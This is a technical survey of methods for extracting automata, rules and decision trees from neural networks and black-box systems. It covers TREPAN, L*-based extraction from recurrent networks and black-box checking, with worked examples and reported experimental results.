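Sancus is a security architecture for small networked devices. It runs trusted code in an *enclave*, a part of memory that the rest of the system cannot access. Researchers had proved that an attacker who can interrupt the enclave learns no more about its secrets than one who can't. The proof covered a formal model of the processor, and others later found by hand that the real implementation differed from the model.

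*Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) automated this search with a tool called ALVIE. It uses L# to learn what an attacker can observe when the enclave holds each of two secrets, with and without interrupts. If only the attacker with interrupts can tell the secrets apart, the implementation lacks the property proved for the model, and ALVIE returns a sequence of actions that anyone can rerun on the real system.

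ALVIE found two new mismatches and all but one of the known ones. In the new attacks, the trusted program resets the machine. An attacker with interrupts can measure when this happens and infer which branch of the program ran, and the choice of branch can depend on a secret. When ALVIE finds no attack, its guarantee is only probabilistic.

### Industrial controllers and small hypotheses

Pellen and colleagues measured how early black-box checking finds faults, using 77 models that earlier projects had learned from real systems. Thirty came from controller software at ASML, a maker of chip-production machines, and the rest from implementations of Bluetooth and other communication protocols. Together, these models broke 310 of the rules the researchers checked.

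In an average run, black-box checking found 278 of these violations. Where the full model could be learned, finding a violation took on average 3% of the queries needed to learn the model first and then check it. One ASML controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules.

Even these incomplete hypotheses helped guide testing. On a subset of 48 faults, black-box checking found all 48. A tester that worked only from the rules, without learning a model, found 32, although it could run ten times as many tests.

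Black-box checking saved far fewer queries when it had to confirm that a system obeys a rule. For systems that obeyed at least one of their rules, it needed on average 92% of the queries that ordinary learning took to finish. This figure leaves out the final conformance test, because Pellen and colleagues already had the correct models and could stop as soon as a hypothesis matched, which someone testing an unknown system can't do.

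### LearnLib and AALpy

Pellen and colleagues name LearnLib and AALpy as the two main tools for active automata learning. LearnLib, from TU Dortmund, offers several learning algorithms and counterexample search methods that users can combine. De Ruiter and Poll used it for their TLS models, as did Maehren and colleagues.

AALpy is a Python library for learning deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic automata. Researchers have used it on neural networks as well as communication protocols. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) describe the library and add methods that build an automaton from recorded behaviour, without queries.

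To use either tool, an engineer supplies an alphabet, a way to reset the system, and a way to send inputs and read outputs. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so resetting it means restoring the initial state. The learning algorithms need no changes to work with such a network.

### What a neural network changes

Networks meet most of the assumptions of Peled and colleagues more easily than software does. The alphabet is known, a reset takes no time, and a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input unless it samples at random. For systems with random behaviour, *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) learns a model with probabilistic transitions.

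Queries are also much faster on a network, which can process thousands of strings in parallel. With black-box software, they can require physical steps. A presentation from SIDN Labs' *Black box security analysis* (2019) describes a Lego robot pressing the buttons of a bank's card reader because the protocol required it. Learning a model of one real implementation of SSH, a protocol for remote login, took two days, about half of which went into testing the final hypothesis.

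This speed allows a larger *k*, but the increase depends on the size of the alphabet. Running 10,000 times as many tests raises *k* by about 13 with two symbols, but by less than two with 200.

A learned model is harder to interpret when it describes a neural network. De Ruiter and Poll could recognise a suspicious state because they knew what a TLS handshake should look like. Nobody designed the states of a trained network, so an unexpected state in its surrogate could be a flaw or a legitimate part of how the network solves its task.

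The greatest difference is that a recurrent network has no useful limit on its number of states. Programmers usually give a protocol a small number of stages, which makes *k* = 2 a reasonable guess. A recurrent network's internal state is a list of numbers that can all change slightly with each symbol. A list of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has up to 2^2048 possible values, which is finite, but no test suite could cover an automaton of that size. If a surrogate passes the W-method, either it matches the network on every string, or the network has internal states that behave differently from all those within *k* symbols of an access string. The tests cannot show which is true.

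## How do rule and tree extractors such as TREPAN decide where to query?

Rule and tree extractors work on networks that keep no internal state from one input to the next, so nobody has to guess how many hidden states there are. But there can still be too many possible inputs to query them all. One network in this section takes 57 positions of DNA as input, each with four possible letters, which allows about 2 × 10^34 inputs. The query strategy therefore determines which parts of the network's behaviour the surrogate captures.

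### The 1994 rule learner

Early rule extractors searched through possible rules and tested each one against the network. With *n* yes/no features there are 3^*n* rules that join conditions with "and", because each feature can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Fifteen features already allow 14 million rules. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as learning from examples instead, and found this more efficient than searching. A rule *covers* an input if the input meets all of the rule's conditions. Their learner repeats five steps:

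1. Draw an example and run the network on it.
2. If an existing rule for that output covers the example, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, write a new rule that lists every feature value of the example. At first it covers only this one input.
4. Try removing each condition in turn. Leave it out if a subset query confirms the shorter rule, and put it back if not.
5. Add the finished rule to the rule set and go back to step 1.

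A *subset query* tests whether the network gives a specified output for every input a rule covers, whereas a membership query concerns a single input.

A small network from Craven's thesis shows what step 4 achieves. It has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" if the weights of the true inputs total more than 9. Suppose the learner draws an example in which *x*1, *x*2 and *x*4 are true and the other two are false. The total is 10, so the network outputs "yes". No rule exists yet, so the learner writes one with five conditions and tries to shorten it.

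| Condition removed | Lowest sum the shorter rule allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *x*1 is true | 4 | put back |
| *x*2 is true | 6 | put back |
| *x*3 is false | 10 | leave out |
| *x*4 is true | 10 | leave out |
| *x*5 is false | 6 | put back |

The finished rule gives "yes" if *x*1 and *x*2 are true and *x*5 is false. It covers four of the 32 possible inputs, while the network outputs "yes" on eight. The examples still uncovered lead to two more rules that add two inputs each, and the rule set then matches the network exactly.

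The uncovered example serves as a counterexample. If the surrogate outputs "no" wherever no "yes" rule applies, it disagrees with the network on any uncovered input that the network labels "yes". Removing conditions extends the correction to neighbouring inputs. Because a subset query has confirmed every rule, a correction never introduces a new error, unlike the refits of the toy classifier and the intermediate hypotheses of L\*. With finitely many inputs, the rule set can only get closer to the network. However, it may need a great many rules to match the network, and the learner still has to find each uncovered case by drawing examples.

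The subset query is the weak point. Computing the lowest sum answers it for a single-layer network. For networks with hidden layers, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) offers a test that uses linear programming to bound each unit's activation. The test treats the hidden units in a layer as independent, so it can fail to confirm a valid rule. The learner would then put back conditions it could have left out and end up with more and narrower rules.

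Craven switched to membership queries for TREPAN partly because they take less computation and work on any model that can classify an input. He also replaced rules with a tree, because a tree assigns an output to every input from the start, while finding the inputs that no rule covers gets harder as a rule set grows.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN begins by running the network on its own training examples and using the outputs as labels. The first tree is a single leaf, which gives every input the most common label. TREPAN then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test and attaches new leaves below it. It expands the leaf with the highest value of

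reach × (1 − fidelity).

A leaf's *reach* is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at it, and its *fidelity* is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. Reach × (1 − fidelity) estimates the leaf's contribution to the tree's total disagreement with the network.

Ordinary decision-tree algorithms have less data at deeper nodes because each test divides the training examples among branches, so tests near the bottom may depend on a handful of cases. TREPAN instead adds new queries at each leaf until the leaf reaches a minimum sample size, which Craven and Shavlik set to 1,000 in their 1995 experiments and Craven raised to 10,000 in his thesis.

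The new inputs must satisfy every test on the path to the leaf. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature separately from a model of the training data. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses their frequencies. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on each training value and draws from the sum of the curves. Drawing features separately ignores how they depend on one another, so TREPAN could, for example, pair a toddler's height with an adult's weight. The 1996 version reduces this problem by building a new model from the training examples at a leaf when their distribution differs significantly from the one higher up in the tree.

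Most decision trees test one feature at a time. TREPAN can also use *m-of-n tests*, which an input passes if it meets at least *m* of *n* listed conditions. To build one, it finds the best single-feature test and then keeps adding conditions, leaving *m* unchanged or raising it by one. It compares candidates by *information gain*, which measures, in bits, how much the test's result reduces uncertainty about the network's output.

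To draw an input that passes an m-of-n test, TREPAN picks conditions from the test at random, favouring the likelier ones, and makes them true until the input passes. This slightly distorts the sample. In Craven's example, an input must meet at least one of two conditions, whose separate probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. The likelier condition should hold in 75% of such inputs, but it holds in 80% under his procedure.

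### One expansion in numbers

In this made-up example, the tree has three leaves.

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Reach × (1 − fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 96.0% | 0.020 |
| B | 30% | 78.4% | 0.065 |
| C | 20% | 75.0% | 0.050 |

TREPAN expands B because more inputs reach it, even though C has the lowest fidelity. If 120 training examples reach B and the minimum sample is 1,000, TREPAN draws 880 new inputs and runs the network on them.

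Suppose three yes/no features *a*, *b* and *c* matter at this leaf, each is true in 30% of inputs independently of the others, and the network outputs "yes" when at least two are true. In a typical sample of 1,000 inputs, the network then outputs "yes" for 216 and "no" for 784. The leaf's label is "no", so the tree is wrong on the 216.

| Test | Inputs that pass (yes / no) | Inputs that fail (yes / no) | Information gain | Correct after the split |
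|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 153 / 147 | 63 / 637 | 0.147 | 790 |
| at least 1 of *a*, *b* | 216 / 294 | 0 / 490 | 0.251 | 784 |
| both *a* and *b* | 90 / 0 | 126 / 784 | 0.225 | 874 |
| at least 2 of *a*, *b*, *c* | 216 / 0 | 0 / 784 | 0.753 | 1,000 |

The search starts from *a*, which ties with *b* and *c* as the best single-feature test. It moves to "at least 1 of *a*, *b*", which has the highest information gain of the two-condition tests, although splitting on it would not change fidelity. Adding *c* and raising *m* to 2 gives "at least 2 of *a*, *b*, *c*", which separates the outputs perfectly. This split raises the tree's overall fidelity from 86.5% to 93.0%, and the next leaf to expand is C.

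TREPAN closes a leaf for good once it is confident that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same output. The user sets the largest tolerated share of exceptions, ε, and the accepted risk of being wrong. If every output so far has been identical, the number of outputs needed is

*z*²(1 − ε) / ε,

where *z* depends on the accepted risk. With both settings at 5%, as in the 1995 experiments, *z* is 1.645 and 52 identical outputs are enough. Growth also stops at a size limit, which was 15 tests in 1995 and 31 in the thesis. The later version keeps every intermediate tree and returns the one with the highest fidelity on held-out data.

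### What the experiments found

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN in 1995 on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. They used the heart-disease records described earlier, voting records of members of Congress and two DNA tasks. One DNA task was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts reading a gene, and the other was to recognise stretches that code for proteins. For comparison, they also trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, directly on the data.

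| | Voting | Promoters | Protein coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 15 | 57 | 64 |
| Examples | 435 | 468 | 20,000 |
| Accuracy of network | 92.2% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 90.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 89.2% | 84.4% | 90.3% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 95.9% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Tests in TREPAN's tree | 11.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Tests in C4.5's tree | 20.1 | 11.2 | 155.0 |

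TREPAN's heart-disease trees had 11.8 tests on average, against 17.5 for C4.5. Counting tests understates the size of TREPAN's trees, because one m-of-n test can list many conditions. Its promoter trees had 23.8 conditions on average, about twice as many as C4.5's 11.2. These promoter trees also agreed with the true labels more often than with the network they were meant to describe.

In his thesis, Craven added two tasks, predicting the stress in English words and diagnosing faults on telephone lines. Fidelity across the six tasks ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. He then removed parts of TREPAN one at a time to see which mattered.

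- **New queries.** Using only the relabelled training examples clearly lowered fidelity on three tasks and made little difference on two. On the telephone task, fidelity was considerably *higher* without new queries. Craven's explanation is that the features there depend strongly on one another, so drawing them separately produced misleading samples.
- **The model of the data.** Drawing inputs uniformly instead lowered fidelity considerably on three tasks, most of all on the telephone task.
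- **Choosing the leaf.** Growing the tree one whole level at a time gave almost the same fidelity as expanding the leaf with the most disagreement. The main benefit of TREPAN's order was that the user could stop at any size.

So the choice of leaf, the part of TREPAN that responds to the current tree's mistakes, added little on these tasks. The distribution of the queries mattered more. The network's answers on unrealistic telephone faults correctly described its behaviour, but the tree used up tests on inputs that were not in the test set. Those queries might be preferable for a surrogate meant for unusual inputs.

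Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that predicts whether the dollar will rise or fall against the German mark. The tree's first test brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and about thirty more did not significantly improve it. He attributes this to the network's predictions clustering around zero, so that small changes in the input often flip the output between "up" and "down". Similarly, a tree with four tests chose the same action as a network controlling lifts in a simulated building about 90% of the time, and most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally.

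Despite results like these, Craven and Shavlik (1999) argued in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research, the technique had not had the impact it should have had.

### Is TREPAN a counterexample loop?

TREPAN is only partly a counterexample-guided loop. Every sampled input for which the network's output differs from the leaf's label is a counterexample to the current tree, and leaf B above had 216 of them. These counterexamples determine which leaf TREPAN expands and which test it adds. But TREPAN draws inputs from its model of the data and counts the disagreements among them rather than searching for disagreements, so it easily finds common ones but finds rare ones only by chance.

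TREPAN also never revises an earlier test or reopens a closed leaf, whereas VIPER, a later extractor for control policies, trains a new tree in each round. A poor early test does limited harm because later tests below it can still correct the outputs, though the tree grows larger. Closing a leaf too soon does more harm. Suppose TREPAN has found the boundaries of the toy classifier at 2.6 and 7.2. The leaf for numbers above 7.2 still contains the sliver from 9.40 to 9.41, which makes up 0.36% of that leaf. A sample of 52 random numbers misses the sliver about 83% of the time. When that happens, TREPAN closes the leaf, and the error stays in the tree no matter how many queries remain.

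### Splits from counterfactual examples

Later methods place their splits where the model's output changes. A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to an input that would alter the output, such as the extra income that would have led a bank's model to approve a loan it refused. Unlike a counterexample, it compares two outputs of the same model, so it needs no surrogate.

Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore (2022), in *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis*, use counterfactuals to choose the thresholds of a decision tree. They start from training examples that the model classifies correctly and compute a counterfactual for each one. The search minimises the total change plus a penalty for every feature it alters, so most features stay the same. Each feature *j* that changes by more than a small margin ε*j* supplies a threshold:

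*t* = *x*′ + ε*j* · sign(*x* − *x*′),

where *x* is the feature's original value and *x*′ its value in the counterfactual. Suppose all incomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the applicant's is 0.40, the counterfactual's is 0.52 and the margin is 0.01. The threshold is then 0.51. The counterfactual lies just past the model's boundary, and the formula steps back by the margin.

Thresholds that many counterfactuals share probably mark important boundaries, so the user can discard the rarer ones. The remaining thresholds turn each feature into a few yes/no questions. With so few questions, an algorithm can find the best possible small tree. The search would take too long if it had to consider a threshold between every two neighbouring data values.

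On the toy classifier, this kind of search is much better than random sampling at finding the sliver. From 9, which the network labels "no", the nearest "yes" is at 9.40. An exact search reaches the sliver from any "no" above 8.3, about 17% of the range, while a random query hits it 0.1% of the time. The search has to be exact because one that tries numbers in steps of 0.1 could hit the edge at 9.4 or jump over the sliver, depending on where it starts.

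Exact searches are fast only for some models. Piccialli and colleagues tested their method on gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. With 100 trees of one test each, finding a counterfactual took around a hundredth of a second. They note that neural networks do not allow the same explicit formulation, so a network would need a different solver or an approximate search.

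Their experiments also leave open whether the resulting trees imitate the model well. They fitted trees at most three tests deep to the true labels of six datasets, and they report accuracy instead of fidelity. Accuracy was similar to that of an earlier method that takes its thresholds directly from the boosted trees. Keeping only the more frequent thresholds preserved that accuracy on every dataset except one, called magic. There, discarding thresholds left so many examples with opposite labels indistinguishable that any classifier would have got almost 20% of the training data wrong.

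The method computes all its counterfactuals before it builds the tree, so it is not a refinement loop either, but its data would suit one. The model gives an example and its counterfactual different outputs, so a tree that gives both the same output must be wrong about at least one of them. Checking the pairs against a finished tree would therefore produce counterexamples without further queries to the model.

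*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) reverses the roles by using a tree to find counterfactuals. The tree is a surrogate for an optimisation problem instead of a neural network. For example, if a planning model opens no health centre in a district, residents might ask how much larger the district's population would have to be for it to get one. Answering exactly is too slow for problems of realistic size, so the tree predicts whether a given change to the problem's numbers would produce the desired result. A solver then searches the leaves marked "yes" for the smallest change.

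One tree extractor concentrates its sampling near the boundary in two stages. It first samples changes close to the current numbers, widening the range until at least one works, and then draws more samples around each change that works. The tree only uses tests based on a family of flat surfaces, each defined by a possible solution of the original problem. Under mild assumptions, the smallest change that works provably lies on one of these surfaces.

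In their small example with two adjustable numbers, one edge of the correct region is the slanted line where the numbers add up to 10. Their tree tests the sum and describes the region exactly. A tree that tests one number at a time would have to approximate the edge with a staircase, and each counterexample near the edge would only add another step. Craven had raised the same difficulty for networks whose boundaries are not parallel to the axes. Querying near a boundary does not help much if the surrogate's tests cannot express the boundary's shape.

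Goerigk and colleagues train a tree and then draw further samples. Some of these fail even though they fall in a leaf marked "yes", which makes them counterexamples to the tree. The method searches along the line between such a point and the best working change in the same leaf for a smaller change that still works, but it does not update the tree. On knapsack and facility-location problems, it found good counterfactuals much faster than the existing methods they compared it with.

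## How can a recurrent network's hidden states reveal disagreements?

Black-box tests alone can't rule out that a recurrent network has internal states that no test has reached. With white-box access, Weiss and colleagues read the network's hidden states directly and use them to choose which strings to test. They pass any disagreements to L\*. Their search finds counterexamples that random sampling would almost never hit, but it can't prove that none are left.

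### A recurrent network as an infinite automaton

A recurrent network stores what it has read so far in a list of numbers, its *state vector*. The network starts with a fixed vector. As it reads each symbol, one function computes the next vector from the current vector and the symbol. Another function classifies any vector as "accept" or "reject". A DFA likewise has a starting state, transitions and labels, but it has finitely many states, while a network can produce a new vector for almost every string.

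*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives each input sequence its own automaton state, then merges the states of sequences whose hidden-state vectors can no longer be told apart. In the networks that Weiss and colleagues study, two strings almost never produce exactly the same vector, so merging only identical vectors would leave an automaton far too large to use.

A made-up network has a state vector of two numbers, *x* and *y*, which starts at (1, 1). The symbol *a* multiplies *x* by −0.9, and *b* multiplies *y* by −0.9. The network accepts if both numbers are above 0.1. *x* is positive when the number of *a*'s is even, and *y* is positive when the number of *b*'s is even. On strings of up to 21 symbols, the network therefore accepts exactly the even–even language from the section on L\*. Four states would be enough to describe this behaviour, but the vectors never repeat.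 After one, two and three *a*'s, *x* is −0.9, 0.81 and −0.729.

### From vectors to regions

A *partition* divides the space of vectors into finitely many regions, each of which then counts as one state. In 1996 Omlin and Giles observed that the vectors of trained networks tend to form clusters. They assumed that similar vectors lead to similar behaviour, and built a DFA from a partition as follows:

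1. Start with the network's initial vector. Its region is the starting state.
2. If the current vector's region is new, label it with the network's output for this vector. Then feed the network each symbol from this vector and record which regions it reaches.
3. Do the same for each vector reached, but go no further from a region that already has its transitions.

Each region gets its label and transitions from the first vector to reach it. The resulting DFA, called an *abstraction* of the network, is wrong wherever a region contains vectors that behave differently.

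Omlin and Giles chose the partition by *quantisation*, which cuts the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals. With two intervals per number, a vector of 8 numbers gives 256 regions, and a vector of 50 gives about 10^15. Later researchers used *k-means clustering*, which sorts a sample of vectors into *k* groups of similar ones. This gives far fewer regions, but the user has to choose *k*. Both methods fix the partition before the extraction starts, so they can't split a region that turns out to be too coarse.

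### Walking through both automata at once

Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and split it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse. When L\* produces a hypothesis, their procedure feeds the same symbols to the abstraction and the hypothesis, and records which hypothesis state is paired with each region. L\* produces only minimal automata, in which no two states behave alike, so if the abstraction and the hypothesis are equivalent, each region must be paired with exactly one hypothesis state. Several regions may share the same state.

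- In a *classification conflict*, the network's output for the current vector differs from the label of the hypothesis state. The string that led there is a counterexample.
- In a *partitioning conflict*, two strings *u* and *v* reach the same region but different hypothesis states. Some suffix *s* then makes the hypothesis label *us* and *vs* differently, while the abstraction gives them the same label. At least one of the two automata is wrong, and running the network on *us* and *vs* settles which. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample for L\*. If the hypothesis is right about both, the network really does treat *u* and *v* differently, and the procedure splits the region.

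Before splitting a region, the procedure also tries the suffix on every earlier string that reached it, because a counterexample is preferable to a split. After a split, the comparison restarts. The procedure keeps the partition from one equivalence query to the next.

The table shows the partitioning conflicts for the made-up network. The first hypothesis is the two-state automaton from earlier. It starts in its accepting state q0 and moves to q1 on either symbol. From q1, it stays there on *b* and returns to q0 on *a*.

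| Equivalence query | Strings in one region | Hypothesis states | Suffix | Network's outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε, *a* | q0, q1 | ε | accept, reject | split at *x* = 0.05 |
| 1 | ε, *b* | q0, q1 | ε | accept, reject | split at *y* = 0.05 |
| 1 | *a*, *ba* | q1, q0 | ε | reject, reject | *ba* is a counterexample |
| 2 | *a*, *ab* | 010, 000 | *a* | accept, reject | split at *y* = 0.05 |

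In the third row, the hypothesis accepts *ba* and the network rejects it. From this counterexample, L\* builds the correct four-state automaton for the even–even language. The last split puts two vectors that the network rejects into different regions, because the network accepts *aa* but rejects *aba*. With four regions, every transition matches, and the procedure confirms the hypothesis.

Every counterexample is genuine, so L\* again creates no spurious states. A fixed partition can create them if its regions are badly placed.

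### How the procedure splits a region

For most splits, Weiss and colleagues use a *support-vector machine*, a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of points as far as possible from both. They use a version that can draw curved boundaries to separate the vector that caused the conflict from the earlier vectors in its region. If it separates the new vector from only some of the earlier ones, later conflicts can trigger further splits. Each split adds exactly one region, however many dimensions the state vector has, and a decision tree stores the boundaries.

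Starting with one region can lead the comparison to confirm a wrong surrogate. Suppose a network rejects the empty string and every one-symbol string, as a network for email addresses should. The first hypothesis of L\* is then a single rejecting state. The comparison finds one region and one state, checks strings of at most one symbol, and confirms a surrogate that rejects everything.

The first of two measures that reduce this risk is to check extra strings. The user can supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the procedure tries both at every equivalence query. Alternatively, the procedure tests 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before confirming a hypothesis.

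The second measure is a much more aggressive first split. The procedure finds the ten components in which the conflicting vector differs most from the average of the others, and cuts the whole space halfway across each of those gaps, creating up to 1,024 regions. In one set of experiments on poorly trained networks, the final partitions averaged between 1,029 and 1,035 regions, so the support-vector splits had added only about five to eleven.

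### Tests on 180 networks

For their main comparison, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. They trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, two common types of recurrent network, on each DFA. Each extraction had a 30-second limit, after which the procedure returned its latest hypothesis.

They ran quantisation and k-means on the same networks. Quantisation used two intervals per number and had a time limit of 500 seconds. For k-means, they sampled 5,000 vectors per network, tried seven values of *k* between 1 and 31, and kept the automaton with the highest fidelity on a test set.

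The table gives average results for the ten-state languages, with fidelity measured on random strings of 100 symbols. Quantisation often ran out of time before it found all transitions, so the last column shows the share of strings that its automaton could process to the end.

| Network and hidden size | Fidelity, refinement loop | States, refinement loop | Fidelity, k-means | States, quantisation | Strings covered, quantisation |
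|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 88% | 67.8 | 65% | 77,538 | 44% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 75% | 83,402 | 32% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 89% | 64,720 | 0% |
| GRU, 50 | 92% | 76.2 | 84% | 100,417 | 27% |
| GRU, 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 94% | 103,488 | 34% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 99% | 82,378 | 0% |

When quantisation covered a string, the string's label was almost always right. Weiss and colleagues point out that this may be because nearly every vector was the only one in its region.

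K-means did about as well as the loop on GRUs trained on five-state languages but much worse on LSTMs. The paper does not explain this difference. The loop did worst on the smallest networks, which had also learned their languages least well, with test accuracies of 91% and 94%. Larger networks were easier to describe because they had learned the ten-state language almost perfectly.

Weiss and colleagues then repeated the extractions with only a minimal first split and no random test strings. In most settings, the procedure accepted nearly every first hypothesis without finding a counterexample. Surrogates for five-state languages had about two states, and fidelity fell to between 54% and 75%. On these languages, the loop worked only because the original first split and random test strings gave it something to refine.

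### Balanced parentheses

Random sampling can also be enough for small languages. The seven Tomita grammars, which include the even–even language, are benchmark languages whose DFAs have at most five states. The abstraction method extracted each DFA correctly in under a second, and random sampling also did so in about ten seconds each.

A harder test used strings of letters and parentheses in which the parentheses must balance. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings each, with up to 11 levels of nesting, and gave each search method 400 seconds.

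| | Abstraction | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest nesting depth, GRU | 8 | 2 |
| Greatest nesting depth, LSTM | 8 | 3 |
| Fidelity on training strings, GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| Fidelity on training strings, LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% |

The shortest string with two levels of nesting has four symbols. With 28 symbols in the alphabet, a random string of that length has a 1 in 614,656 chance of matching it, and the sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. The sampler took 32.6 seconds to find a nested counterexample for the GRU, and 231.5 seconds to find its last one for the LSTM, a string of 24 symbols. The abstraction method found each of its counterexamples within 14 seconds, and almost all consisted only of parentheses.

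With each of these counterexamples, L\* generally extended its hypothesis by one level of nesting, so that it handled every string up to the new depth. But no DFA can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, so if a network had learned the language perfectly, the loop would add states forever.

The GRU had not learned balanced parentheses perfectly. The second-to-last counterexample was a deeply nested, unbalanced string that the network accepted, and the next hypothesis no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that roughly handled three levels of nesting but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

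### Two networks with perfect test scores

The email network from the first section had made no errors on its training and test data, yet it accepted "25.net". The search also found that it accepts "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". After 178 seconds L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states. The search found the next counterexample in 4.43 seconds, but L\* could not finish processing it before the 400-second limit.

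The 134-state automaton classified the training strings hardly better than chance. The network labelled all of these strings correctly, so the automaton's fidelity to it on them was also near chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can represent this network's behaviour. K-means did no better, returning an automaton that rejects every string.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues describe an LSTM trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. The network had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the intended automaton. Someone who knew the intended language might have stopped there, but the search continued and 85 seconds later found that the network wrongly accepts "aca11".

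This surrogate had grown to 118 states by the 400-second limit. It agreed with the network on all training strings and on at least 99.9% of random strings of each length tested. The other network also had a perfect test score and a surrogate with more than 100 states, but that surrogate was close to useless.

### Why long runs stall inside L\*

When the loop runs out of time, the slow part is usually building the next hypothesis, not searching for counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues measured this on 40 networks that had been trained on languages with ten states and ten symbols but had test accuracies below 80%. Finding a counterexample or splitting regions took less than 1.5 seconds per equivalence query on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds building a single hypothesis.

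Extraction can require many membership queries because the observation table is large. With 800 states and ten symbols, it has at least 8,001 rows, and each new suffix column can require a query for every row.

Increasing the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds raised average fidelity on ten-symbol strings by only three to five percentage points, to 81–89%, while the surrogates grew from roughly 110–140 states to 730–830. Returning the last abstraction instead would have lowered fidelity to 61–68%. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L\* with a faster learner such as TTT.

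Long counterexamples make the problem worse. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues used a language model trained to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket. They treated a string as accepted if the model gave each of its symbols, and the end of the string, at least a 1% probability. Sampling from the model's predictions found a 57-symbol counterexample in under a second, but L\* did not produce another hypothesis within the 400-second limit. With samples of at most ten symbols, the loop produced 23 hypotheses in the same time. This is why the abstraction method returns the shortest counterexample it has found.

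### Does clustering cope better with imperfect networks?

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) argue that clustering is more reliable than the L\* method of Weiss and colleagues when networks are imperfect. They trained 3,600 networks on eleven languages and extracted automata with both methods. For the even–even language, whose DFA has four states, L\* sometimes produced automata with more than 200 states, while those from clustering mostly had fewer than ten.

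However, Dave and colleagues scored the automata on how well they recognised the target language, not on fidelity to the network. A faithful surrogate of a flawed network must reproduce its errors, which takes more states and lowers this score. A small automaton that leaves out the errors may therefore score higher despite being less faithful. The comparison on 180 networks did measure fidelity, and k-means was less faithful than the loop on the imperfect networks.

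Their results on bracket languages are harder to explain this way. LSTMs and GRUs easily reached almost 100% accuracy, but some automata that L\* extracted from these networks scored below 50%. An automaton that does badly on a language its network recognises almost perfectly must also have low fidelity on those strings, as happened with the email network.

### When hypothesis and abstraction agree

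Weiss and colleagues state that a hypothesis that agrees with the abstraction may still disagree with the network. The abstraction takes each region's transitions from a single vector, so it can miss other vectors in the region that behave differently.

In the made-up network, the procedure wrongly confirmed the four-state surrogate for the even–even language after looking only at short strings. But *x* shrinks with every *a*. After 22 *a*'s it is 0.098, just below the 0.1 needed for acceptance, so the network rejects this string and the surrogate accepts it. The surrogate's fidelity is 100% on strings of up to 21 symbols, so random tests of up to ten symbols would never reveal the problem. The network rejects every string of more than 40 symbols, while the surrogate accepts half of all strings of 100 symbols, so its fidelity at that length is 50%.

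The procedure also stopped too early in a real run. Weiss and colleagues report that it confirmed a two-state automaton for one LSTM trained on a five-state language. They give only the average fidelity across that network and two others, about 93%. If the other two surrogates were perfect, the two-state one agreed with its network on about 80% of strings. They suggest making the first split finer when sampling shows that a surrogate is too simple.

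### Splitting with a flat boundary

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the support-vector machine with a simpler calculation. If two vectors *h*₁ and *h*₂ must be in different regions, the new boundary is the flat surface halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them:

(*h*₂ − *h*₁) · (*v* − *m*) = 0, where *m* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2

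A vector *v* belongs to one region if the left side is positive and to the other otherwise. For the vectors (1, 1) and (−0.9, 1) from the first split, this gives the same boundary as before, *x* = 0.05. The two methods differ when a region already contains several vectors, because the support-vector machine is fitted to all of them.

Their search also differs in that it works through all strings in order, up to the greatest length in the training data, instead of skipping regions it has already visited. It splits a region if the network accepts one vector there and rejects another. It stops after ten splits without a counterexample, after searching five symbols beyond the length of the last counterexample, or after ten seconds.

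Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this on the seven Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages, using one small LSTM and one small GRU for each. According to their summary, the surrogates matched 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs on every test string. They tested all strings of up to 15 symbols, or up to ten for three-letter alphabets. That is only about 65,000 strings for a two-letter alphabet, so these results are little evidence of how well the surrogates match on longer inputs.

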